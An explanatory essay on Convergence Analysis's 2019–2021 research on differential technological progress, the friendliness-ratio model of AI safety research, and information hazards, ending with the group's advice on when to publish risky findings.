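# Convergence's research on differential technological progress and information hazards

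## The ideas Convergence started from, 2002–2019

Convergence Analysis, or Convergence, is a small research group that studies how to reduce existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Between 2019 and 2021 it published a series of essays on how to steer technology away from catastrophe and how to handle true information that can do harm. Most of them appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and on LessWrong, a site for debate about reasoning and artificial intelligence. The main authors were Justin Shovelain, Michael Aird and David Kristoffersson, who was also the group's chief executive.

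Convergence explained why it existed in a 2019 paper, *A case for strategy research*, by Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson. They sorted research by how directly it guides action. Values research settles what to aim at. Strategy research, which they defined as "high-level research on how to best achieve a high-level goal", turns the aim into a plan, and tactics research works out how to carry out part of that plan. If the aim is to reduce existential risk, the plan might include easing the competition over human-level AI, and a tactical question might be how to build trust between the American and Chinese governments. The paper argued that people worried about existential risk roughly agreed on the aim but did not know which actions helped, which did nothing and which did harm. People who act without knowing this rely on some unexamined rule, such as persuading influential people of whatever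 seems important, and a clumsy approach to the wrong policymaker can make governments less willing to take the danger seriously.

They also thought that work at any level starts slowly because nobody has yet sorted out the questions. It speeds up as answers suggest new questions, then slows again once researchers have either solved the big ones or found them intractable. Effort should then move down a level. By this account, strategy research on existential risk was still in its slow early stage in 2019.

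Rozendal and colleagues conceded that if human-level AI is close, acting on today's best guess may be better than careful planning, and that strategy research can itself spread dangerous knowledge. A commenter named Max suspected that this kind of research had already found nearly all the major considerations it could reliably find, but said Convergence could prove him wrong by producing valuable strategy research within a few years. Kristoffersson accepted the test but warned that foundational research may need time. The test is fair, and it is better than arguing in the abstract because hardly anyone disputes that plans are useful, and the disagreement is over whether this kind of research produces any.

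The essays that followed built on two concepts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and on a small mathematical model that Shovelain had published with Ozzie Gooen in 2015.

### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) began from the premise that if a technology is feasible and has large commercial potential, probably nobody can prevent its development. The world has many independent powers and limited surveillance, and a technology that needs no rare materials or large factories is easy to develop in secret. An imperfect ban is good enough for some technologies, such as ozone-destroying chemicals, because a few illegal producers do not wreck the atmosphere. But with a self-replicating machine that can live in the natural environment, a single breach of the ban could cause an existential catastrophe.

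Bostrom thought people can still influence how fast different technologies develop, and perhaps the order in which they arrive. This led to the principle of differential technological development, which calls for slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. In biotechnology this means promoting vaccines, antibacterial and antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics, while delaying biological weapons and the means of delivering them for as long as possible. Delaying a weapon is worthwhile even if it is eventually developed, because the world will by then have vaccines and detectors. The argument against bans therefore doesn't defeat the case for changing the order. It does weaken the case for delay, because delaying a weapon requires some of the same control over other people's laboratories as a ban,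 whereas speeding up defences does not.

The principle leaves open which technologies to speed up and which to slow down. Bostrom counted superintelligence, an intellect far beyond human level, among the technologies worth having early. He reasoned that humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that a superintelligence could help with other risks, for instance by shortening the gap between dangerous nanotechnology and the defences against it. He thought nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer.

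Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon broadened Bostrom's principle in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI. They pointed out that a good outcome from AI depends on more than technology in the ordinary sense, because someone may also have to solve problems in decision theory (how a rational agent should choose) and the theory of value before the first superhuman system exists. They recommended differential intellectual progress, defined as "prioritizing risk-reducing intellectual progress over risk-increasing intellectual progress", which includes Bostrom's principle as a special case. For AI, this means that work on safety should outpace work on capability, so that safe superhuman systems come before arbitrary ones. This is in some tension with Bostrom's wish for an early superintelligence,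 although both positions follow from the same rule and differ over what to apply it to first.

Brian Tomasik, whose main concern is preventing suffering, went further in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013). He suggested that advancing technology may do harm on balance, while advancing social science is probably good. The essay opens with Isaac Asimov's remark that "science gathers knowledge faster than society gathers wisdom". Its best argument is a thought experiment in which people in the Middle Ages develop technology fast enough to reach the verge of general AI. Their institutions and beliefs would also improve quickly, but they would still lack the centuries of moral and political learning that slower progress allowed.

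Bostrom's concept ranks technologies against one another, so it cannot express the claim that technology as a whole is moving too fast relative to something that is not a technology. Aird made this point in 2020, writing for Convergence Analysis, and proposed three nested definitions to distinguish the different uses. Tomasik's claim is also much harder to establish than Bostrom's. A vaccine is fairly clearly safer than a pathogen, but it is far less clear whether economic growth or education adds more to wisdom than to dangerous power, and Tomasik listed the net effect of both as uncertain. The Internet is a technology that also spreads wisdom, and reflection confined to careful people could make matters worse by letting careless people get ahead.

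### True information that can do harm

Bostrom's other contribution was the concept of an information hazard, which *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defined as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or could spread, and may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The restriction to true information matters because people know that falsehoods can do harm, but a general presumption in favour of knowledge makes the dangers of true information easy to overlook.

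Convergence drew mainly on the distinctions between forms of information in Bostrom's long typology. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. For example, the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb may be all a capable developer needs to work out the rest. An attention hazard can arise even when the facts are already public. Someone who wants to do harm has a vast number of possible methods to choose from, and a public debate that dwells on defence against viral attack points them towards viruses. Trying to suppress information can also draw attention to it. Peter Wright's memoir *Spycatcher*, which Bostrom found rather dull, became a bestseller in the 1980s after the Thatcher government tried to ban it.

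Bostrom catalogued these harms but deliberately did not weigh them against the benefits of information, so his typology includes no advice on whether to publish. Convergence tried to fill that gap in 2020, though Shovelain had already tried to weigh the harms and benefits numerically for one kind of research.

### The friendliness ratio

In *FAI Research Constraints and AGI Side Effects* (2015), Gooen and Shovelain considered research on how to make artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe. AGI here means an AI that can do all the intellectual work a human can. It is friendly if humans would favour its values, and otherwise unfriendly. The problem is that work on friendly AI tends to teach people something about building AGI of any kind, so it may hasten unfriendly AGI.

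Let F be the amount of research still needed for friendly AI, and G the amount still needed for any AGI at all. Gooen and Shovelain called f = F/G the friendliness ratio and believed it to be well above 1. For friendly AI to come first, all research from now on must produce, in total, more than f units of friendly AI research for each unit of AGI research. A higher f therefore makes the task harder for later researchers.

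Now suppose a project produces p units of friendly AI research and g units of AGI research. The remaining amounts fall to F − p and G − g, and the project has made the task easier if

(F − p)/(G − g) < F/G.

Multiplying out gives GF − Gp < GF − Fg. The term GF cancels, which leaves Gp > Fg, or

p/g > F/G.

So a project helps, in this sense, only if its own ratio of friendly AI research to AGI research exceeds the friendliness ratio, F/G. Equivalently, its leakage ratio, g/p, which is the AGI research it releases per unit of friendly AI research, must be below G/F.

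In Gooen and Shovelain's main example, 2,000 units of friendly AI research and 200 units of AGI research remain, so the threshold is 10 and the maximum leakage ratio is 0.1. They compared three projects. The last column below assumes that each project leaks one unit of AGI research.

| Project | Friendly AI research per unit of AGI research | Leakage ratio | Friendliness ratio afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
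| Rat simulation | 6 | 0.17 | 1,994/199 ≈ 10.02 (worse) |
| Mathematics paper | 11 | 0.09 | 1,989/199 ≈ 9.99 (better) |
| Technical advocacy for friendly AI | 14 | 0.07 | 1,986/199 ≈ 9.98 (better) |

The rat simulation fails although six-sevenths of its output is safety research. In the other example, 2,000 units of friendly AI research and only 20 units of AGI research remain, a ratio of 100. A paper with 20 units of friendly AI research and one unit of AGI research would leave 1,980 and 19, raising the ratio to about 104, even though the paper looks admirable. The ratio rises because the paper completes 1 per cent of the remaining friendly AI research but 5 per cent of the remaining AGI research.

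Stating the test in shares also answers part of a complaint from readers. Gooen and Shovelain left their units undefined and said only that the two kinds were directly comparable, and one commenter likened the result to a video game in which players collect research points. The condition p/g > F/G is the same as p/F > g/G, and neither side of the second inequality depends on the unit. The test still requires an estimate of how much of each road a project covers, which is hard to make.

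A commenter on *FAI Research Constraints and AGI Side Effects* made a more damaging point, proposing to compare a project with the world average instead. If the world produces two units of friendly AI research for every three of AGI research, and will go on doing so, then a project that yields three units of friendly AI research and four of AGI research is beneficial, whatever the friendliness ratio. The four leaked units of AGI research bring AGI closer, and in the lost time the world would have produced 4 × 2/3, or about 2.7, units of friendly AI research, slightly less than the three the project supplies. With a friendliness ratio of 10, Gooen and Shovelain's test would nevertheless reject the project.

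The two tests agree when the world's output is close to the ratio it needs, which means the race is nearly tied. This is also the only case where a small project could change the outcome. When the world is far behind, their test is too strict, because it rules out projects that would reduce the amount of friendly AI research still undone when AGI arrives.

### A venture in a race with everyone else

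The other half of the 2015 post deals with a group that takes it upon itself to ensure that friendly AI comes first. Write F'i and G'i for the friendly AI and AGI research that this venture produces each year, and F'e and G'e for what the rest of the world produces. At constant rates, the world has enough research for friendly AI after F/(F'i + F'e) years and enough for AGI after G/(G'i + G'e) years. The venture needs the former to be the shorter:

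F/(F'i + F'e) < G/(G'i + G'e).

Cross-multiplying and dividing by G gives F'i + F'e > f(G'i + G'e), and hence

F'i > f(G'i + G'e) − F'e.

The venture must therefore produce f units of friendly AI research for each unit of AGI research it leaks. Even if it leaks nothing, it has to produce more than fG'e − F'e units every year to offset what outsiders do. With the earlier amounts of 2,000 and 200, suppose outsiders produce 10 units of AGI research and 5 of friendly AI research a year. The venture must then produce more than 10 × 10 − 5 = 95 units. If it produces 115, it can leak just under 2 units of AGI research, a leakage ratio of less than 0.02, whereas the simple project test would have allowed 0.1.

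Starting the venture five years late makes the problem worse, because outsiders will by then have brought the remaining amounts down to 1,975 and 150. The friendliness ratio rises to about 13.2 and the minimum to about 127 units a year. Gooen and Shovelain therefore warned that slow progress could leave almost no research safe to produce.

They found the numbers "a bit depressing" and looked for reasons to be more hopeful. Companies keep much of the hard AI work private. A leak matters only if it reaches the group that eventually builds an AGI, so safety organisations could share risky results among themselves, and the "venture" might be several of them acting together. Both suggestions depend on secrecy, and it is doubtful how far secrecy can be relied on.

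### Objections to the model

The most searching criticism came from a commenter called jessicat, who thought the model had the structure of the problem wrong. In jessicat's view, friendly AI research tries to reduce friendly AI to an AGI problem by finding a design that would be safe given sufficiently capable components. The example was a proposal that, if it worked, could run on ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Finding such a reduction might well take less work than building AGI. Once it was found, friendly AI would need progress in AGI, and the right policy would be for AGI researchers to develop the capabilities without publishing them or running an unfriendly system in the meantime.

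The reply was that the model can account for this. If researchers can find a reduction that reliably makes a future AGI friendly, then F is simply the work of finding it, and it helps if that work is easy. This holds only if F means the knowledge of how to make an AGI friendly, not everything required to build one. If F also included all the AGI research, the world could never reach F before G. Jessicat recognized this and split the problem into two stages, with little leakage while researchers look for the reduction and a great deal once they start building. During the building stage, capabilities sufficient for an unfriendly AI would almost certainly exist first, so jessicat wanted them kept secret and not shared with too many people. The author who replied found that prospect frightening and doubted that such a secret would last more than 20 years.

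Others in the thread questioned whether the mathematics added anything. One called it "mere ornamentation" on an idea that fits in a sentence, and another asked how anybody would measure F or G. A defender compared the model to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying poorly known factors, and has at least helped people see what to ask. This defence is reasonable up to a point. The derivations show that safety research can do harm on balance and that the standard rises with delay, neither of which is in the one-sentence version. But Gooen and Shovelain estimated none of the inputs, so a researcher cannot use their model to determine whether a particular paper meets the standard.

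The model assumes that a threshold exists for AGI, that one exists for friendly AI, that whichever the world reaches first decides the outcome, that research rates stay fairly constant, and that the venture and the outside world do not affect each other's rates. In the exchange with jessicat, a reply on the post's behalf called the third assumption "the most controversial, and hopefully false". Under that assumption, the first AGI either ruins or saves everything more or less at once. If people instead have a long time to work with an AGI as it develops, safety research done after G still counts, and the reply granted that the model is then not very useful. Another commenter thought people were less likely to have enough time than it might seem. This commenter argued that it is unrealistic for an AI to become able to destroy the world within moments, but not unrealistic for one to become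 dangerous over the weeks, months or years that a team would need to check its motives.

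## Differential progress: definitions, order and direction, early 2020

Bostrom's principle of differential technological development is that people should slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones. It doesn't include a procedure for choosing what to build next or a way to tell whether the world is heading in the right direction. By 2020, writers were also using several names for it without explaining the differences. Convergence worked on all three problems in January and February of that year.

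### Building the safeguard first

In *Safety regulators*, Shovelain (2020) noted that most discussion of the principle compared rates of progress or amounts of remaining work, as the friendliness ratio of 2015 did. He had seen little on how one technology can keep another from doing harm. To discuss this, he used "capacity" to mean any technology, resource or plan that changes the world or enables people to change it.

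Control over something new typically develops in four stages. At first people could not generate electricity. Then they could produce sparks now and then, without knowing what to do with them. Later they could send current into their homes, though it sometimes electrocuted someone or started a fire. Finally, insulation and fuses made it mostly safe. A fuse is a safety regulator, Shovelain's term for a capacity that limits the harm of another capacity. People could bear the harm electricity did before good fuses existed. With a technology that could cause an existential catastrophe, the harm of the middle stages might outweigh all its benefits, including those it would have brought once it was safe.

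Ideally, people would compare whole plans and choose the best, but that is hard. As a shortcut, Shovelain proposed taking only steps that immediately leave the world better off, which computer scientists call a greedy algorithm. A capacity is "available" if people could implement it immediately, and "unlocked" if doing so would also be safe and beneficial, given the other technology that exists. Developers following the rule implement a capacity if it is unlocked. If it isn't, they either implement an unlocked safety regulator for it first or choose a different capacity. A regulator may need a regulator of its own, so developers may have to implement several before the original capacity.

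Shovelain's worked example was nuclear power. Access to radioactive material let people learn, through experiment and calculation, how to control a chain reaction. This unlocked the use of controlled chain reactions, which they then implemented. The example simplifies the history. Control over the reaction stops a reactor from running away, but it does not stop a government from using reactors to make plutonium for bombs, which was the purpose of the first large ones. A regulator protects against a particular harm, so a capacity is only really unlocked if somebody has also considered the other harms.

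Shovelain acknowledged that the rule can miss plans that are worse at first but better later. For instance, research on a live pathogen might add a little risk now but lead to a vaccine that removes much more. He also pointed out that something else may later make a safe capacity dangerous, and that implementing a locked capacity can be right if its regulator will be ready before the harm occurs. These exceptions cover many of the hard cases, so the rule works better as a default that people need a reason to depart from.

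A commenter on *Safety regulators* raised what they called the knowledge problem. People usually learn how to make a technology safe from the harm it causes in the second and third stages. The worst problems get attention because the technology's users want it to stop hurting them. This works for harms that are frequent and prompt enough to measure, but it is not clear that it works for rare and very severe ones. The objection is serious because the rule matters most for technologies where even the first accident would be unacceptable. Developers would have to design the regulator from theory and small tests, and could never be very sure that it was good enough.

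Another commenter asked how the scheme applies to a bridge, whose function of getting people across includes keeping them safe. It is hard to say which part of a bridge is the regulator, but this may not matter much because builders already have strong reasons to provide that kind of safety.

### Distance and direction

Shovelain's rule concerns the next step. In *State Space of X-Risk Trajectories*, Kristoffersson and Shovelain (2020) tried to represent the whole route on a graph ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). In their main example, one axis is the world's distance from unfriendly AI and the other is its distance from friendly AI. The world starts some way from both and tends to get closer to both as technology advances. The path it takes is its trajectory. When either distance falls to zero, the world has reached a permanent outcome, which mathematicians call an absorbing state.

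Convergence used a diagram without numbers, but invented ones make it easier to follow. Suppose friendly AI is 100 units away and unfriendly AI is 10, and that each year the world moves 8 units towards friendly AI and 1 towards unfriendly AI. A new research programme would raise yearly progress towards friendly AI from 8 units to 12.

| Situation | Years to friendly AI | Years to unfriendly AI | Which comes first |
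|---|---|---|---|
| No programme | 12.5 | 10 | Unfriendly |
| With the programme | 8.3 | 10 | Friendly |
| With the programme, but unfriendly AI is only 6 units away | 8.3 | 6 | Unfriendly |
| No programme, and all research goes twice as fast | 6.25 | 5 | Unfriendly |

Two researchers could agree about what the programme would do but disagree about whether it is enough, because one thinks unfriendly AI is 10 units away and the other thinks it is 6. Kristoffersson and Shovelain hoped the graph would help people find such disagreements, which are easy to mistake for disagreements about the programme's effects.

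In practice, nobody knows where the world is or how fast it is moving. Convergence therefore proposed replacing the starting point with a probability distribution over positions, then repeatedly applying a transition matrix. This matrix lists the chances of moving from each position to every other. The result is something like a random walk that drifts in one direction, and the probability of each outcome is the share of possible paths that end there. Progress may also come in jumps, since a few insights could move the world a long way in a short time.

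Kristoffersson and Shovelain never settled on a measure of distance. They mentioned hours of work, bits of information, computing time, calendar time and probability as candidates, and suggested using several together. The graph's meaning depends heavily on the choice. If distance means hours of work, the graph is close to a picture of the 2015 model. If it means probability, calling unfriendly AI "near" only means that it is likely, which the graph was supposed to help determine. Without a measure, two researchers can use the graph to find out what they disagree about, but not who is right.

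In the comments, Siebe Rozendal, who had worked on Convergence's paper on strategy research, derived a practical rule: the ratio of progress towards the good outcome to progress towards the bad one should be at least the ratio of their distances. If friendly AI is 100 units away and unfriendly AI is 10, a project must produce at least 10 units of progress towards friendly AI for each unit towards unfriendly AI. People often assume that research is beneficial if it brings the good outcome closer by more than the bad one. A project that produces 5 units and 1 unit does this, but it leaves distances of 95 and 9, which raises the ratio from 10 to about 10.6.

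Aird noticed that Rozendal's rule resembles the test Gooen and Shovelain derived in 2015, and it has the same weakness of being too strict when the world is far behind. Rozendal also suggested refusing to fund any project with at least a 1 per cent chance of a ten-unit step towards unfriendly AI. This is useful because a project can have an excellent average ratio and still carry a small chance of covering all the remaining distance to unfriendly AI at once. Rozendal doubted that anyone could enforce such a policy while China, the United States and the European Union were competing, but he thought researchers could still apply it to themselves if they allowed for being too optimistic about their own work.

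A commenter, nathanhb, rejected the whole approach in 2023. Nathanhb compared the path to safe AI to a narrow ridge with deadly falls on both sides, and thought no route avoided a long stretch of danger. The danger would begin once a greedy person could give a model internet access, tell it to make a lot of money, and succeed. Nathanhb thought that point was only a few years away whatever safety researchers did, so carefully choosing research that helps safety more than capability would be "entirely irrelevant to the strategic landscape". Both safety research and governance would be necessary anyway.

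nathanhb suggested, as a personal view that might be mistaken, that safety researchers barely affect when dangerous AI arrives. If that is right, they can stop worrying about small leaks and do the most useful safety work they can find. This is reasonable for a single paper but less convincing for a large research field, because its leaks add up.

### Whether speeding up makes things worse

A commenter called adamShimi, who was thinking of moving from distributed computing to AI safety, illustrated the difference between the two fields with an arrow from the world's current position, showing its direction and speed. Better computing lengthens the arrow, so the world moves faster in the same direction, while safety research turns it. Kristoffersson replied that this was exactly the intuition the model was meant to convey. In the last row of the table, doubling the speed of all research brings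 the same bad outcome in half the time. On this view, general acceleration is neutral at best, and it is harmful if it removes years in which someone might have changed the world's direction.

Economists had already given a reason to doubt this. By March 2020 Aschenbrenner was arguing that faster growth in a dangerous period raises risk at first but improves humanity's chances in the long run, and Aird included the paper in a list of sources on differential progress. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, developed the argument further. Let A be the level of technology and δ(A) the hazard rate at that level, meaning the probability of existential catastrophe per year. Add up the hazard over all future time and call the total X. The probability that humanity never suffers such a catastrophe is then e^(−X). The same total can be added up over levels of technology:

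X = ∫ δ(A) × (dt/dA) dA,

where dt/dA is the time that civilisation spends at each level. Acceleration shortens that time and leaves δ(A) as it was, so X falls. If a dangerous stage has a hazard of 1 per cent a year, getting through it in 10 years adds 0.1 to X, whereas taking 20 years adds 0.2. Stopping altogether is the worst choice in this model, because the hazard at the final level goes on for ever and catastrophe becomes certain.

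The other half of their argument is that people become willing to give up more for safety as they get richer, because a little more consumption matters less to them and survival matters more. The hazard may therefore rise and then fall as technology advances, and faster growth brings the safer period sooner. In their simulation, the current hazard is 0.1 per cent a year and the chance of long-run survival is about 65 per cent. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. In a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) concluded that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and "may easily be high", since stagnation isn't safe if any risky technology already exists.

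This conflicts with Convergence's work less than it seems to. Trammell and Aschenbrenner take the path of technological development as fixed and ask how fast it should proceed. They accept that speeding up vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may do more good than speeding up or slowing down everything. Their result also depends on where the risk comes from. If the risk comes from making each discovery, and doesn't depend on how quickly one discovery follows another, then going faster doesn't change the total risk, because people make the same discoveries either way. The risk from the race between friendly and unfriendly AI is mostly of this kind.

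Acceleration can also be disastrous if safety improves with time but does not keep up with technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which the hazard at time t is A/(1 + t)². If A grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the total hazard is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14 per cent. If A grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the total hazard is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. The argument about wealth also has a weak point, since it assumes that governments spend roughly the right amount on safety, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite other researchers who think they spend far too little.

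Their argument is therefore persuasive for dangers that already exist, such as nuclear weapons and pandemics, because slower progress delays a remedy. It is much weaker for AGI if making AGI safe takes years of research and institution-building that people cannot speed up along with everything else.

### What counts as differential progress

Aird's post for Convergence Analysis dealt with definitions. The Effective Altruism Forum's topic page *Differential progress* dates the post to 24 April 2020, but it must have appeared by 19 February, when someone commented on it. Aird revised it later.

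Two of Aird's three nested categories were already in use. The narrowest is Bostrom's differential technological development, which falls within differential intellectual progress, a category covering gains in knowledge generally. The widest is differential progress, which Aird defined as "prioritizing risk-reducing developments over risk-increasing developments" of any kind. It could include spreading democracy or emotional stability, or discouraging nationalism. Aird did not claim that any of these would reduce risk, and he listed economic growth as both a possible risk-reducer and a possible risk-increaser. "Progress" here means any lasting change, good or bad. When a commenter objected to that usage, Aird agreed that "development" would be a better word but kept the established terms because he worried that changing them would cause confusion.

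Another commenter could not see where intellectual progress ended, since somebody learns something in almost any successful project. Aird answered with a sharper test: an action counts as intellectual progress if a change in knowledge was a necessary step on the causal path from the action to the result. If someone comes to support democracy because I taught them how it works, the change in their knowledge was necessary. If I win them over with a rousing speech, they may also learn that I am a good speaker, but that isn't why they now support democracy, so the speech counts only as differential progress in the wide sense. Likewise, an action counts as technological development if a change in technology was a necessary step.

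The test resolves the commenter's difficulty, but arguably makes the categories less neatly nested. For example, fitting existing air filters in more buildings changes the technology people use but hardly depends on anyone learning anything. Bostrom later used "technology" broadly enough to include institutional designs and ideologies, and in that sense his original term covers nearly everything in Aird's widest category. The choice of label matters little because the advice is the same in all three categories. The labels are mainly useful for reminding people who think first of laboratories that there are other ways to reduce risk.

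Aird's distinction between differential progress and doing good matters more. Giving out bednets to prevent malaria may be excellent even if it has no effect on existential risk. Delaying a very slightly risky technology that would greatly improve people's lives counts as differential progress, but could still be wrong on balance. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, favours faster AI largely for the medicine and prosperity it could bring to people alive today, and someone with that view may accept everything Aird says about risk.

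### Advancing safe things or slowing dangerous ones

Aird suggested that it may often be better to advance what reduces risk than to slow what increases it. People like new technology, funding and access to knowledge, so attempts to restrict them meet more resistance. Bans on lines of research also have a patchy record, which is a reason to demand stronger evidence before trying another. Advancing something useful often brings other benefits too, and such benefits are often lost when something is held back. Aird said that his suggestion needed more evidence than he could give.

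He also thought the public debate neglects the option of advancing safety. When people argue about gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them, they mostly ask whether the research does more good than harm. They could also ask whether to put more money into reducing the risk.

His case is good where the safe thing is separate from the dangerous one, as a vaccine is from a biological weapon. It is weaker for AI, where safety research may itself speed up dangerous systems, as Gooen and Shovelain had warned. Slowing a technology can also achieve things that advancing another cannot. Aird made some of these clearer in *"Slower tech development" can be about ordering, gradualness, or distance from now* (2021), which separates three reasons for wanting a technology later:

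- **Ordering.** Some specific safeguard should come first. A commenter's example was to have good screening for dangerous DNA sequences before cheap benchtop DNA printers. Delay is only a means to this, and speeding up the screening would do as well.
- **Gradualness.** Development in small steps gives people more warnings, and more time to work on safety once they can see what the technology will look like.
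- **Distance from now.** More years allow more safety work of every kind, including norms and laws that nobody has yet planned.

Aird's preference for advancing safe things fits the first reason best. A delay justified by the third reason is less targeted but less fragile, because it does not depend on anyone identifying the right safeguard in advance.

A commenter called Pattern raised a further problem. Suppose technology A does both good and harm, and technology B, which would prevent the harm, can only be built from A. Slowing development would then seem wise until A arrived, but foolish once people urgently needed B. Aird agreed that this can happen, but thought the principle could account for it by counting B among A's effects. A would then be less dangerous than it looked, or might even reduce risk overall. He admitted that Bostrom's original formulation does not make this obvious,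 and referred Pattern to Shovelain's post on safety regulators.

Shovelain's rule, however, permits neither technology, because it forbids building A until B exists, and B can't exist until A does. A could be built only under his exception for a regulator that will be ready before the harm occurs. Applying that exception requires estimating how long B will take and how much damage A could do in the meantime. If that damage includes an existential catastrophe, refusing to build A may be right, even though it means never having B.

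## Information hazards and distorted ideas, 2020

Besides deciding what to research, a safety researcher may have to decide whom to tell about a result that helps people build dangerous systems. Convergence Analysis' *Information hazards and downside risks* (2020) is a series of posts about such disclosure decisions, starting from Bostrom's concept of an information hazard.

### What the term covers

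Many people who used the term "information hazard" had never read Bostrom's 34-page paper, and Aird thought some of them misunderstood the term. He wrote *What are information hazards?* in early February to correct them.

An information hazard is a risk of harm, so a paper on a technology that looks dangerous creates a hazard even if the technology turns out to be safe. One commenter objected that information can be hazardous without anybody knowing it. Aird replied that the concept is most useful before the event, when people must act on what they know. The commenter then gave the example of firing a gun with a bullet in one unknown chamber, where an empty click doesn't show that pulling the trigger was safe.

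Aird preferred the term "potential information hazard" when nobody has a specific reason to expect harm, and he advised against applying the label to all of biology. A reader of the Convergence Analysis post on the EA Forum had wondered whether all basic research would count, which would make the concept empty. The reader suggested estimating how far a piece of research is from any concrete danger.

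Bostrom's definition also requires the information to be true, and it includes information that endangers people who don't know it. Some people used "information hazard" only for knowledge that harms whoever learns it, such as a film spoiler. Bostrom's definition includes spoilers, but it also covers instructions for a nuclear weapon, which mostly endanger people who have never seen them.

Aird added in the comments that hazardous information may still be worth sharing, because its benefits can outweigh the risk. Calling something an information hazard is therefore a reason to weigh its effects. The commenter who had objected that hazards can go unnoticed also asked whether several ideas could be dangerous only in combination. Aird thought so, in a sense, and gave the example of early nuclear physics, which might have been almost entirely beneficial if certain other discoveries had never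 followed. But he preferred to say that the early research was already hazardous, given the chance that those discoveries would follow.

### A map of effects

Aird next sorted an action's effects by whether whoever is assessing the action sees them as positive or negative, and by whether the person acting intends them. Deaths in a terrorist attack are negative and intended. A downside risk is the possibility that an action meant to do good has a negative, unintended effect. The harm from an information hazard can be intended or unintended, because a scientist may publish a weapon design by mistake or in the hope that an army will use it.

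His main example was someone thinking of becoming an AI safety researcher:

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| **Intended** | Progress towards safe AGI; a salary that allows donations | None |
| **Unintended** | Interesting conversations; better medical diagnosis from more capable AI | Faster progress towards unsafe AGI |

The last entry is both a downside risk and an information hazard, since the harm would come from true findings about how to build capable systems. Aird thought this risk might make the whole career harmful on balance. At the least, someone who foresees it can choose safer topics and watch for signs of trouble.

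The map is a checklist and doesn't include the size or probability of an effect. Aird also acknowledged that the line between intended and unintended effects is blurred. For example, a government might introduce mass surveillance to prevent catastrophes while knowing that it could lead to totalitarianism. The blurred line hardly matters for the decision, because a foreseen harm counts the same whether or not anybody intended it.

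### Potency and rarity

Convergence Analysis published its main advice on 23 February 2020, in *Information hazards: Why you should care and what you can do*. Aird and Shovelain wrote it for people who study advanced technologies or catastrophic risks, or often think about them. They argued that such people have a real chance of coming across dangerous information, and that it is hard to take back once it is out. Malicious people may also lack imagination, so it may be surprisingly easy to think of something they haven't.

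Worrying about every fact would be paralysing, so Aird and Shovelain offered a quick test. Under this test, information that has nothing to do with advanced technologies or catastrophic risks is no cause for worry. For other information, they suggested first considering its potency, meaning how large an effect it could have, given the number of people affected and the effect's intensity and duration. If the potency is high, they suggested then considering its counterfactual rarity, meaning how few others already have the information or would soon get it anyway. They proposed a corresponding test for information that may do good.

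| Information | If it may do harm | If it may do good |
|---|---|---|
| Low potency | Share it freely (what you had for breakfast) | Don't bother to assess it further (the number of marbles in a jar) |
| High potency, low rarity | Act on its use (control nuclear materials, since everyone knows nuclear weapons are possible) | Help people use it (provide clean water, since most people know that they should wash their hands) |
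| High potency, high rarity | Think hard, and consider limiting its development or spread (a new way to engineer a virus) | Consider developing or spreading it (a cure for cancer) |

The test came from a 2019 post by Shovelain and Gómez Emilsson, *Why Care About Meme Hazards and Thoughts on How to Handle Them*, which used novelty instead of rarity. Rarity is the better criterion because an obvious next experiment may be entirely novel today, but hiding its result achieves little if three other laboratories will run it next month.

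For information that is both potent and rare, Aird and Shovelain listed possible responses, very roughly from the mildest to the most extreme:

1. Develop and share the information as usual.
2. Develop it, but don't share it yet.
3. Think more about the risks, before going on or while doing so.
4. Frame it carefully, for instance in dry academic language with nothing dramatic or military about it.
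5. Share only part of it, such as the risk of accidents but not of deliberate misuse, after checking that others couldn't reconstruct the rest.
6. Share it with only some people. A biology student who finds a weakness in the health system might tell the authorities and nobody else.
7. Don't develop or share it.
8. Watch for others who are developing it, and warn them.
9. Make rediscovery less likely, for instance by destroying notes and no longer recommending the work that led to the idea.

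Two further responses change what happens if the information gets out: developing countermeasures, and improving the values or abilities of the groups that might use it. People can combine responses. It is usually easier to move from caution to openness than the other way.

### An invented case

In a hypothetical case, a researcher in a small safety group wants to detect when an AI agent drifts away from its instructions during a long task. She develops a good test for drift and, along the way, discovers a cheap change to training that greatly reduces it. Agents trained this way would be easier to supervise, but they could also complete much longer tasks for anyone, including criminals.

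The subject is an advanced technology, so she considers potency, which is high because the change works on most large models. She then considers rarity. The change is counterintuitive and she knows of nobody else working on it, so she guesses that others would need two years to find it. She should therefore think hard and look through the list.

Publishing the test for drift would provide much of the benefit and reveal little about how to reduce drift. After checking that a skilled reader couldn't work out the training change from the test, she decides to publish the test alone. She also sends the full result to three researchers she trusts. One replies that two companies have been using a similar change for months. She had overestimated the rarity of her discovery. Because its rarity is low, her time is better spent persuading those companies to run her test.

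### What the test leaves open

Aird and Shovelain said plainly that they had not given clear guidance on which response to choose. A little arithmetic shows why potency and rarity cannot settle it. Suppose others would publish a result in T months anyway, so that publishing today makes it public T months early. If each month does b units of good and h units of harm, the net effect of publishing is

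T × (b − h).

With b = 3 and h = 5, publishing two months early causes a net harm of 4 units, and publishing two years early causes 48. Rarity (T) determines how much the decision matters, but whether to publish depends on whether b is larger than h. The test is a good way to decide when to stop and think, but it doesn't help to estimate b or h.

The formula also leaves out the order of events, so it may undervalue a delay if a safeguard will be ready in the meantime.

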